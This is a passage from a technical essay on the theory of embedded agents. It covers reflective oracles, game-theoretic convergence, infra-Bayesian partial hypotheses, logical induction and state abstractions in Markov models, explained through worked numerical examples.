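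A program with access to the oracle can also compute the Bayes-optimal policy over this set. The first step of the proof is to show that such a program can compute the agent's overall forecast, which is a mixture of all the environments. Forecasting the next step requires the mixture's probability for the history so far, but that probability depends only on shorter histories, so the calculation isn't circular.

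Next, the program estimates how much reward it can expect after each action. Because rewards are bounded and later ones are discounted, it can ignore everything beyond some distant step with little error. That leaves the choice between actions. If two actions have exactly the same value, better estimates will never confirm the tie, and an ordinary program might keep comparing them forever. The agent instead constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

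$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

where $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If $\alpha$ is better the answer must be 1, and if $\beta$ is better it must be 0. If they are equal, either answer leads to an optimal action. In a single round of matching pennies, the value of heads to the matcher is $n$ and the value of tails is $1-n$, so the formula reduces to $n$. His query in the earlier example is therefore a special case of this one.

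An oracle program can thus carry out the Bayes-optimal policy. If a computable game contains several such agents, another oracle program can describe the game and all of them, and that program is in every agent's list of hypotheses. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth about a world that contains other equally capable agents.

### When the players reach equilibrium

A grain of truth does not guarantee that the players will act well. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents, each with a grain of truth, that play matching pennies without knowing which game they are in. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the mismatcher always plays heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But under each agent's prior, any change of behaviour is very likely to lead to zero reward forever, so neither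 tries one and learns that it is mistaken.

Leike and colleagues therefore prove convergence in unknown games for agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning the expected gap between an agent's future reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero. Thompson sampling has this property because it explores enough to correct such priors. If every player uses it, then for any positive $\varepsilon$ the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to one. The result covers only situations that arise in play, since the agents may still have wrong beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

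Exploration can also do lasting damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that an agent that has incapacitated itself still counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from then on. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weak guarantee when some mistakes are permanent.

### Arbitrary games and the shared oracle

Wyeth and colleagues complete the argument for Bayesian players who know the game. They say that the 2016 work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a single mixture strategy that the oracle programs can compute, and it gives positive weight to every strategy those programs can carry out. Players who use this mixture to predict each opponent meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so they converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues also correct a claim in the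 earlier paper by showing that players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

The extended theory for unknown games covers players with different sets of actions and includes fuller proofs. The result holds for any computable game in extensive form, which can describe a single long game with hidden information and no repeated rounds. Limit-computable Thompson samplers converge to approximate best responses even if they begin without knowing that other players exist.

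Their solution avoids Nachbar's result because the set lacks the third property on his list. One strategy in the set goes through all the oracle programs in order, and at step $t$ does the opposite of what program $t$ would be more likely to do. Every deterministic strategy appears in that order, so each eventually takes an action that the strategy doing the opposite would never take at that step. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is countable and cannot accommodate payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how to complete the programs that may not halt, and this affects the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

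That influence makes the solution less natural, because each player's forecast depends partly on how the oracle happens to fill the gaps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this a conceptual drawback, since the way the oracle fills them is unrelated to how simple a hypothesis is. The paper notes that the bound on predictive loss still holds in computable environments.

Wyeth and colleagues have a more serious doubt about the assumption that all players consult the same oracle. They call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify. Different reflective oracles can complete the same program in different ways, and if each player had its own, the oracles would have to answer consistently about programs that consult one another. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, but two strangers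 playing matching pennies have no obvious source for one.

### Agents that predict themselves

In these constructions the agent's own policy is still separate from the environment it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by making each hypothesis a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent predicts what it will do as well as what it will see, and updates on both. To evaluate an action, it predicts what would happen given that it had taken that action.

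An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be an exact copy, which will make the same choice, or a stranger who cooperates half the time, and its own choice is no evidence about which. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.75, so it expects 2.25. If it defects, that probability is 0.25 and it expects 2, so it cooperates. If it instead assumed the other player would cooperate with probability 0.5 regardless of its own choice, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

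This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, considers only what an action causes, and so recommends defection even against an exact copy. The framework's argument for the evidential approach is that an embedded agent's choice is an event within the world the agent is predicting, not an intervention from outside. Someone who rejects that argument could still accept the framework's account of self-prediction, but not its conclusion about cooperation.

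An agent that predicts its own actions still needs an oracle, because a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are ordinary programs is not itself one of those programs. The framework can use reflective oracles or an alternative it introduces, the reflective universal inductor. This inductor answers queries about a single mixture of programs that can themselves query the mixture, and it gives no weight to computations that never halt. However, it requires all agents to share one prior, and it limits the number of queries a program can make for each bit of output. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, with approximate values.

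If the agents' planning horizons grow without limit and their errors shrink to zero, they approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Self-prediction can make this worse, because the agent may treat deviating from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Agents with a fixed planning horizon can provably fail to reach a best response even by the standard of their own beliefs.

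### Equals in a world of complete hypotheses

Reflective oracles show that agents can consistently include each other among their hypotheses, so Emmy could without contradiction consider a world that contains another Emmy. But each hypothesis in these theories specifies a probability for every possible history. The agent averages over infinitely many such hypotheses, and Emmy has no room for even one.

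The oracle is also not part of the world as Emmy is. Every program can consult it, but none produces its answers, and it uses no memory or time in the environment. The limit-computable version could run on a physical machine, but at any finite time its answers might be wrong. The convergence theorems don't cover agents that stop the search early, and Emmy would have to stop it before it outgrew her memory.

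*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests neural networks trained on records of agents predicting each other as a practical counterpart. Such a network predicts without running a nested simulation and fits in finite memory. However, its predictions may be wrong, and according to the paper, training networks to reliably approximate the ideal Bayesian forecast is still an open problem. The network also has to leave out most of the world, and a theory whose hypotheses are all complete gives no guidance about which parts it can safely omit.

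## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent too small to hold a complete true hypothesis about the world may still be able to hold a true hypothesis that constrains only some of the world's features.

### Every even-numbered bit is 0

Suppose an agent observes an endless series of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a computation far too large for the agent to carry out. The agent can store a small class of complete hypotheses, in which the even bits are 0 and each odd bit is an independent coin flip with some fixed bias. These hypotheses are all false because the odd bits are not coin flips. Adding more hypotheses won't fix this, since the agent could not run one that reproduced the computation.

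A partial hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is in the set. In this example, let $K$ be the set of all distributions under which every even bit is certain to be 0. The actual process belongs to $K$ whatever the odd bits are, so this hypothesis is true. It also takes up almost no memory.

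*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) expresses partial hypotheses about bits as a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1:

$$l(\sigma) \le P(1 \mid \sigma) \le u(\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the series so far. For $K$, both bounds are 0 when the next bit is even-numbered. When it is odd-numbered, the bounds are 0 and 1, which rules out nothing. A complete hypothesis is the special case in which the two bounds are always equal.

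Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on all the bits together, so a Bayesian agent can come to favour a hypothesis that is worse on the even bits because it is better on the odd ones. Suppose that under hypothesis A the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. Under hypothesis B each even bit is 0 with a probability of only 0.9, but B includes a rule of thumb that guesses the odd bits with 80 per cent accuracy, and B assigns each guess that probability. If the even bits are in fact always 0, A has a log loss of 1 bit per pair, all of it on the odd bit. B loses about 0.72 bits on the odd bit and 0.15 on the even one, or 0.87 in total. After 100 pairs the evidence typically favours B by about 6,200 to 1. The agent then gives a 10 per cent chance to the next even bit being 1, although this never happens and A ruled it out.

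The agent could also try to average over all the distributions in $K$. In AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy said that this has several problems, including the technical one that it is unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space. Any average would also be a single complete hypothesis. If the odd bits were fair coin flips under that hypothesis, the agent would accept any bet on them at slightly better than even odds, including bets from someone who had run the computation.

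### Choosing by the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent with partial hypotheses should learn and act. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem. The theory's basic objects are older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a long tradition of representing uncertainty by something less definite than a single probability.

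Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the decision rule for an agent whose belief is a set $K$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\mu \in K} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a,b)]$$

The reward $r(a,b)$ depends on the action $a$ and the unknown state of the world $b$. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in $K$, and it takes the action for which this value is highest. Adding mixtures of the distributions already in a set never changes the lowest expected reward, so restricting the theory to convex sets doesn't change which action the agent takes.

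With the even-bits hypothesis, the agent refuses a bet that wins \$1.10 if the next odd bit is 1 and loses \$1 if it is 0, because in the worst case the agent is sure to lose. It accepts a bet with the same payoffs that the next even bit will be 0.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a \$100 bet on red from the unknown urn below the same bet on the known urn, and likewise for black. No single probability of red explains this, because the bets on red and black from the same urn would then be worth \$100 together. If the agent's set contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn, each bet on that urn is worth \$40, and each bet on the known urn is worth \$50.

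*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a case in which an agent with a single probability distribution steadily loses money. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, who may bet on the answer or decline. Bob wins \$1.10 if he is right and loses \$1 if he is wrong. Whatever his distribution, it gives one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting on that answer, as long as he thinks his bet doesn't influence the truth. The answer to each question is yes half the time, and Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of rounds, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of distributions that includes the ways Omega might choose against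 her, so she declines to bet.

The rule can also give an agent a reason to randomise, which a Bayesian never has. In matching pennies, a player who knows nothing about the opponent could lose every round by always playing heads, but flipping a fair coin guarantees winning half the rounds on average, provided the opponent can't predict the flip. Kosoy notes that the rule has the same mathematical form as a two-player game, but the second player only represents the agent's caution about uncertainty it can't quantify.

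### How updating differs from Bayes' rule

An agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set and then chooses by the worst case may abandon its own plans. Suppose a light may come on. If it stays off, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it comes on, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.4 or gamble. Under one distribution, the light comes on with probability 0.9, and the gamble then yields 0.8. Under the other, the light comes on with probability 0.1, and the gamble then yields nothing.

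Before the light comes on, the plan to gamble has an expected reward of 0.82 under the first distribution and 0.90 under the second, so its worst case is 0.82. The plan to play safe gives 0.46 and 0.94, with a worst case of 0.46, so gambling is the better plan. But if the light comes on and the agent updates each distribution separately, the worst case for gambling becomes 0 and the agent plays safe. This happens because the separate updates ignore how unlikely the light was under the distribution that gives this new worst case.

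Infra-Bayesian updating keeps two further facts about each distribution: the probability it gave to the observation, and the reward it led the agent to expect if something else had happened. The scores then remain 0.82 and 0.46, and the agent follows its plan. adamShimi writes in an overview of the theory that this ensures updates don't throw away useful information. The drawback is that the agent must keep track of outcomes that can no longer occur.

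An agent with several partial hypotheses must also decide how much to trust each one. Bayes' rule uses the probability that each hypothesis gave to the observation, but a partial hypothesis may not give a single probability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) replace the rule with a simulated prediction market, an idea taken partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth. The algorithm uses the agent's forecast as the market odds and chooses it so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor gains or loses wealth only when the forecast falls outside the set of distributions its hypothesis allows.

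The even-bits hypothesis has every forecast of an odd bit in its set, so its bettor neither gains nor loses on those bits. If the market gives the next even bit a 90 per cent chance of being 0, the bettor's wealth grows by about 11 per cent when the 0 arrives. The hypothesis therefore gains influence from the bits it describes and loses none on the others, unlike hypothesis A in the Bayesian contest.

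No bettor can hold more than all the wealth, which limits how long the forecast can remain wrong about a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy measure the error in each round by the squared Hellinger distance, a number from 0 to 1, between the forecast and the nearest distribution in the true hypothesis's set. With $n$ hypotheses, the total error is at most $\ln(2n/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 12.2 for any number of rounds. This is close to the limit for Bayesian updating with complete hypotheses.

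A reward forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, and the real average is 0.8. The agent can keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

### What the agent can be sure of earning

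Appel and Kosoy state their guarantees in terms of regret, which is the amount by which an agent falls short of some standard. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under a partial hypothesis $M$. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\theta \models M}\left(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right)$$

where $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always behaves in a way that $M$ allows. The standard is the best reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$ from the start. The environment may change over time, and it may react to what the agent has done.

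One of their bounds covers a robust Markov decision process. The agent moves among $S$ observable states, with $A$ actions available, in episodes of $H$ steps that always begin from the same state. For each step, state and action there is a fixed set of distributions over the next state and reward, and the environment may pick any of them. The agent doesn't know the sets. The rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and at least one permitted way for the environment to behave must keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does. Over $T$ episodes, the regret is then at most

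$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}\right)$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, playing four times as many episodes only doubles the bound, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero.

The result covers an agent that acts, the case where the guarantees for Bayesian agents were weakest. Some of its conditions are still far from Emmy's situation. Every episode starts afresh, so the agent never makes a mistake it can't recover from. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

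Kosoy had earlier proved a theorem about prediction in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* summarises the theorem as constructing, for any countable family of partial hypotheses that meets certain conditions, a forecaster that converges with probability one to the true ones. It also shows that when the partial hypotheses are computable bounds on the next bit, a Solomonoff predictor with access to a reflective oracle converges to the true ones. A mixture of complete hypotheses can therefore learn partial truths, but this predictor needs an oracle, which Emmy doesn't have.

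### How much of the realizability assumption is left

A partial hypothesis can be true but too weak to be useful. The class of robust decision processes includes one in which anything can happen at every step. This hypothesis is true of every environment with the same states and actions, so the regret bound always applies. But an agent can guarantee only zero reward under this hypothesis, so the bound does not ensure that it earns anything. An agent can rely on earning only what it can guarantee under its most informative true hypothesis.

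Choosing for the worst case may also seem too cautious when the world is mostly indifferent to the agent. Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret against all of them will earn at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If a driver's habits are regular and some hypothesis describes them, the agent learns to use that regularity. This doesn't help if the world is benign in a way that none of the agent's hypotheses captures. A stricter standard, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, would address this, but Appel and Kosoy cite a result that for some robust decision processes regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

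Caution is more clearly a mistake when the agent applies it to one decision at a time. In the Ellsberg example, the agent would refuse to pay \$45 for either a bet on red or a bet on black, even though buying both costs \$90 and always pays \$100. It would buy both if it evaluated them together. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has to apply the worst case to its whole plan, which an embedded agent may not have the capacity to evaluate.

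The agent also needs a class of partial hypotheses that it can learn. Kosoy proved that some simple families of partial hypotheses don't allow good regret bounds. In one example, each hypothesis confines the average outcome to one side of a plane that can tilt in any of $D$ dimensions. No single exponent $p$ below 1 gives a regret bound of the form $N^p$ over $N$ rounds for every $D$. As $D$ grows, the unavoidable regret becomes nearly proportional to $N$, so the agent hardly improves with experience. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem of choosing hypotheses by including every partial hypothesis it can describe.

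Partial hypotheses thus weaken the realizability assumption without removing it, and Appel and Kosoy claim only that it becomes "much weaker and more realistic". A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether an agent needs even the weaker assumption, since it can sometimes learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to run it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group whose members are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But if the agent submits a network of $n$ points in which every pair is connected, the first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1, so the agent can identify the function with a single query. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely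 implausible for a class to be broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe, simple enough for someone to specify, and feasible to learn.

### Logical induction

Logical induction gives a guarantee without requiring even a partial hypothesis to be true. It was developed for uncertainty about mathematics, where an agent may know the axioms but not everything that follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the realizability problem arises here too, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that starts from a computable prior and updates on each theorem it proves therefore has no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can oscillate wildly.

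*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays \$1 if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents is a probability of 0.7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch et al., 2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and it exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. A trader can count as efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days traded.

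In the even-bits example, suppose the agent can eventually verify each bit. One trader buys a share in "this even bit is 0" whenever the price is below 99 cents. It makes at least a cent on every purchase, so if the price fell below 99 cents infinitely often, its profit would grow without limit. The market's price must therefore eventually stay at or above 99 cents, and the same argument applies to any other threshold below \$1. The trader doesn't have to predict the odd bits. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, the market's prices don't have to reflect one.

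An algorithm can meet this criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list to a combined "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

None of the traders has to describe the world correctly, but the choice of traders still limits what the agent can learn, much as the choice of experts limits the bounded-loss guarantee. The agent may never notice a regularity that no efficient strategy can exploit. The criterion also doesn't limit how long the prices can take to become accurate, and it covers only beliefs, not how to act on them. The algorithm is computable, but it includes ever more traders, so it would eventually exceed any fixed amount of memory.

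### What an abstraction may omit

Under infra-Bayesianism, an abstraction can omit any detail as long as the rest stays true whatever that detail turns out to be. In a simplified example from Kosoy, an agent sets the traffic lights in a city where residents drive to either the beach or the cinema. Their average total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The agent can keep the total and leave the split unspecified. This is a weaker requirement than lumpability, since the agent only needs bounds, while lumpability requires the coarse variables to predict their own future.

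Each omission lowers the reward the agent can guarantee, since it must plan as though the missing detail might turn out badly. Ignoring the split between beach and cinema lowers that reward only a little if the same light settings work reasonably well for both. If one road were closed half the time without warning, the agent might need to track the closures.

Logical induction lets an agent ignore any pattern that an efficient trader could not profit from, whether or not the pattern matters to the agent. A trader can profit as much from a pattern in bits the agent has no use for as from one in bits its goal depends on, so the market must learn both.

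## What a high-level model must keep

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave out a detail by allowing it to be anything, but it knows only a range for whatever depends on that detail. Other coarse models can give definite probabilities. An engineer can use a boiler's temperature and pressure to predict how it will heat up, without knowing where any molecule is. Such a model omits almost everything about the boiler but can still be right about its own variables.

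### Lumping states together

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose an agent sorts the states into groups and records only which group the system is in. The chain is lumpable if all the states in one group have the same probabilities of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same group and any group $H$,

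$$\sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid x')$$

For example, a chain might have three states, a, b and c, with a and b grouped together. If a and b each move to c with probability 0.2, the system leaves the group with probability 0.2 at each step it is there, whatever happened earlier. A model with two states, "in the group" and "in c", is then exactly true. The switching between a and b could depend on a computation far too large for the agent to run, as long as the chance of moving to c stayed at 0.2.

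Now suppose a moves to c with probability 0.1 and b moves to c with probability 0.5, the system never moves between a and b, and it is equally likely to start in either. Of 1,000 systems, 500 start in a and 500 in b. At the first step, 50 leave from a and 250 from b, which is 30 per cent of the total. Of the 700 that remain, 450 are in a and 250 in b. At the second step, 45 leave from a and 125 from b, or about 24 per cent of the 700. The longer a system has stayed in the group, the more likely it is to be in a, so its chance of leaving falls toward 10 per cent. No Markov model of the groups is right, because any such model has a single, fixed probability of leaving the group.

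Whether an agent satisfies realizability can therefore depend on how it groups the states. Suppose its hypotheses are two-state models with different probabilities of leaving the group. In the first example, one of these models is true, even if the agent could never model what happens inside the group. In the second, all of them are false, even though the agent could easily have stored the full three-state chain. If c returns to a and b equally often, the average stay in the group is six steps, so the agent will settle on a leaving probability of about 0.17. That estimate is too low just after the system enters the group and too high once it has stayed for a while.

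The agent could improve its forecasts by counting the steps since the system last entered the group. But the probability of leaving is different at every count, so perfect forecasts would require the agent to distinguish infinitely many counts. Leaving out a distinction can therefore make the best model larger. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two states are enough to predict a three-state chain, but predicting a badly chosen grouping of its states takes infinitely many.

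### Closed descriptions

An agent that sees only groups can't always tell whether it has left out something useful. Another example from Rosas and colleagues has four states and behaves like a machine that tosses a fair coin one step ahead of its display. Its state consists of the displayed result and the next one. Someone who records only the display sees independent fair tosses. A model that always gives heads a probability of one half describes these tosses exactly, so no test on the display would show a fault in it. But anyone who opens the machine can predict the next result with certainty.

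This model also depends on how the machine starts. If someone sets the hidden result by hand, the next display is no longer a fair toss. Mathematicians call such a chain weakly lumpable, because its groups form a Markov chain only for some starting probabilities. The earlier condition on transition probabilities is strong lumpability, which ensures that the groups form a Markov chain for any starting probabilities.

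Rosas and colleagues call a coarse description informationally closed if the fine details would not improve its predictions of itself:

$$I(\text{fine past}\,;\,\text{coarse future} \mid \text{coarse past}) = 0$$

The group with a leaving probability of 0.2 from both states meets this condition. For the coin machine, the fine state gives one bit of information about the next result, and the display gives none. For the group with leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, knowing whether the system started in a or b gives 0.147 bits about whether it leaves at the first step.

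Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, using two ways to group histories. The first groups coarse histories that lead to the same forecast of the coarse future, and the second groups fine histories by the same test. A description is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every fine difference that affects the coarse future also appears in the coarse record. They prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. They compare closed descriptions to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors.

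However, causal closure guarantees the effects of interventions only if the fine description includes everything relevant; otherwise, it is only a claim about prediction. Causal abstraction is a separate theory that deals directly with how interventions at two levels correspond.

Some closed descriptions are far smaller than the systems they describe. In the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, a randomly chosen particle moves to the other of two chambers at each step. If 60 of 100 particles are in the left chamber, that number falls with probability 0.6, whichever 60 they are. A high-level model therefore needs only the 101 possible counts, not the $2^{100}$ arrangements. Rosas and colleagues also analyse the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which the neurons' next states depend only on how closely their current activity matches each stored pattern. If the network stores five patterns,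 five numbers are enough to predict how those matches will change, however many neurons there are.

Closure alone is easy. If an agent puts every state into a single group, the description is closed, because it correctly predicts that the system will stay in that group. A description that tracks only pure noise is also closed, because nothing in the past helps to predict the noise. Rosas and colleagues treat both descriptions as trivial, because the smallest model that predicts either one has a single state. Like the partial hypothesis that anything can happen, both are true but give the agent no useful information.

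### Groups that are nearly right

Few real systems have exactly lumpable groups. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions are no help in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. They study approximate abstractions, which merge situations similar enough for the agent's behaviour to remain nearly optimal.

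Merging states that differ slightly can even make an agent's estimates more accurate. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often use abstractions when data are limited. Suppose a and b leave their group with probabilities of 0.19 and 0.21, and the agent has watched each for 100 steps. Estimating the two probabilities separately gives a typical error of about 0.04, while pooling the data gives about 0.03. After 10,000 steps in each state, separate estimates are better, with an error of 0.004 against 0.010 for pooling. An embedded agent with little experience may therefore do best with a coarse model that it knows to be slightly wrong.

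### Abstractions for an agent that acts

Whether an agent can safely merge two states also depends on the actions it can take. Suppose states a and b both move to state c with probability 0.2 if the agent waits, but with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, respectively, if it pushes. Merging a and b is safe only if the agent never pushes. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require all states in a group to have the same probability of moving to any given group under each action. Their algorithm takes any initial grouping and finds the coarsest way to split it that meets this requirement. If the states in each group also give the same rewards, researchers call the grouping a bisimulation.

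Bisimulation is the strictest of the five kinds of abstraction defined in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). Most of the others refer to the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what happens when an agent plans with groups of states as if each group were a single state, and when it uses Q-learning, which adjusts an estimate of each action's value after every step.

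| What the states in a group share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group, for every action (bisimulation) | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Value of every action under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Value of every action under the optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
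| Best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | Estimates may not converge, but the actions they rank highest are optimal |
| Best action only | Can give a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

Keeping only the best action can fail. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a room where a box contains \$10, or pick up \$1 and go right to a room where the box is empty. In both rooms the best action is to open the box, because leaving it shut costs \$1. If the agent merges the rooms, its model gives opening the box an average value of, say, \$5. Going right then appears to be worth \$6 and going left only \$5, so the agent goes right and ends up with \$1. An abstraction that also keeps the value of the best action would not merge the rooms, because that value is \$10 in one and \$0 in the other.

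How much an agent can shrink its model by keeping less information depends on the problem. In a grid world from Walsh and colleagues, the agent can move around or turn up two dials, "colour" and "counter", each with $d$ settings. Turning up either dial reduces its reward, and turning up the colour reduces it more when the colour is already high. Colour therefore affects the value of a bad action but not which action is best. The agent must track its position and the colour to keep the optimal value of every action, but it needs only its position to keep the best action and its value. If $d$ is 100, the full description has 10,000 versions of each position, compared with 100 if the agent drops the counter and one if it drops both dials. If the agent keeps only the best action and not its value, it also drops one of the two position coordinates, but planning with the other coordinate alone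 gives a worse policy.

### When the goal changes

An abstraction that fits one goal may fail when the goal changes. In the grid world, an agent that tracks only its position can't tell whether it has set the colour to 40.

The abstraction can also fail when the agent can still state the new goal. Suppose that two rooms each contain \$10, and that only the room on the left has a door to the garden. For an agent that wants money, the best action and its value are the same in both rooms, so it can safely merge them. If its goal changes to reaching the garden, it can still represent the garden but no longer knows which room leads there. A bisimulation would have kept the rooms apart, because trying to walk through the door works only in the left one. A bisimulation remains valid for any new goal that gives the same reward to all the states in a group, but it can't support a goal that depends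 on differences within a group, such as being in one particular state and not another.

Walsh and colleagues propose that an agent should learn from several sample tasks which features matter, and keep any feature that mattered in at least one of them. This works if the agent's future tasks resemble the samples. They acknowledge that an agent with too few samples, or one that meets a rare task, may have dropped a feature it needs.

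### What competence at many goals requires

An agent that has to handle many goals can't rely on an abstraction made for one of them. *General agents contain world models* specifies how much such an agent must have learned about its environment's dynamics.

Besides a finite environment that the agent observes in full, the theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that there are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ of any transition probability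 $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.2 and the agent handles goals of depth 101. If it achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.06. If it achieves only half of the best rate, the limit rises to 0.08. At depth 10,001 and 90 per cent, the limit is 0.006. So an agent that often fails must still have learned an accurate model if the goals it handles are deep enough.

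The observer recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For instance, the agent might have to attempt the same move 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, a competent agent will aim for more than $k$ when $k$ is well below 20 and for at most $k$ when $k$ is well above 20. The observer can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent's choice changes.

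Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. The paper proves that an agent can be optimal for all such goals while its policy gives no information about any transition probability. The bound is also weak for rare events. If $p$ is 0.001 and an agent achieves 90 per cent of the best success rate on goals of depth 101, the bound allows an error nearly five times as large as $p$. An agent could therefore meet the conditions of the theorem without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

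The proof requires the agent to be competent at every goal the proof uses, and few real agents would meet that standard. The paper tests a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, though the experiment covers only a small, fully observed environment.

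The theorem takes the states as given, but an embedded agent has to choose its own. If its states are groups of finer ones, the theorem applies when the groups have fixed transition probabilities under every action. An agent that is competent at goals about those groups must have learned how the system moves between them, but it does not need to know what happens inside them. The group with leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 has no fixed probability for the agent to learn, so the theorem does not apply at that level.

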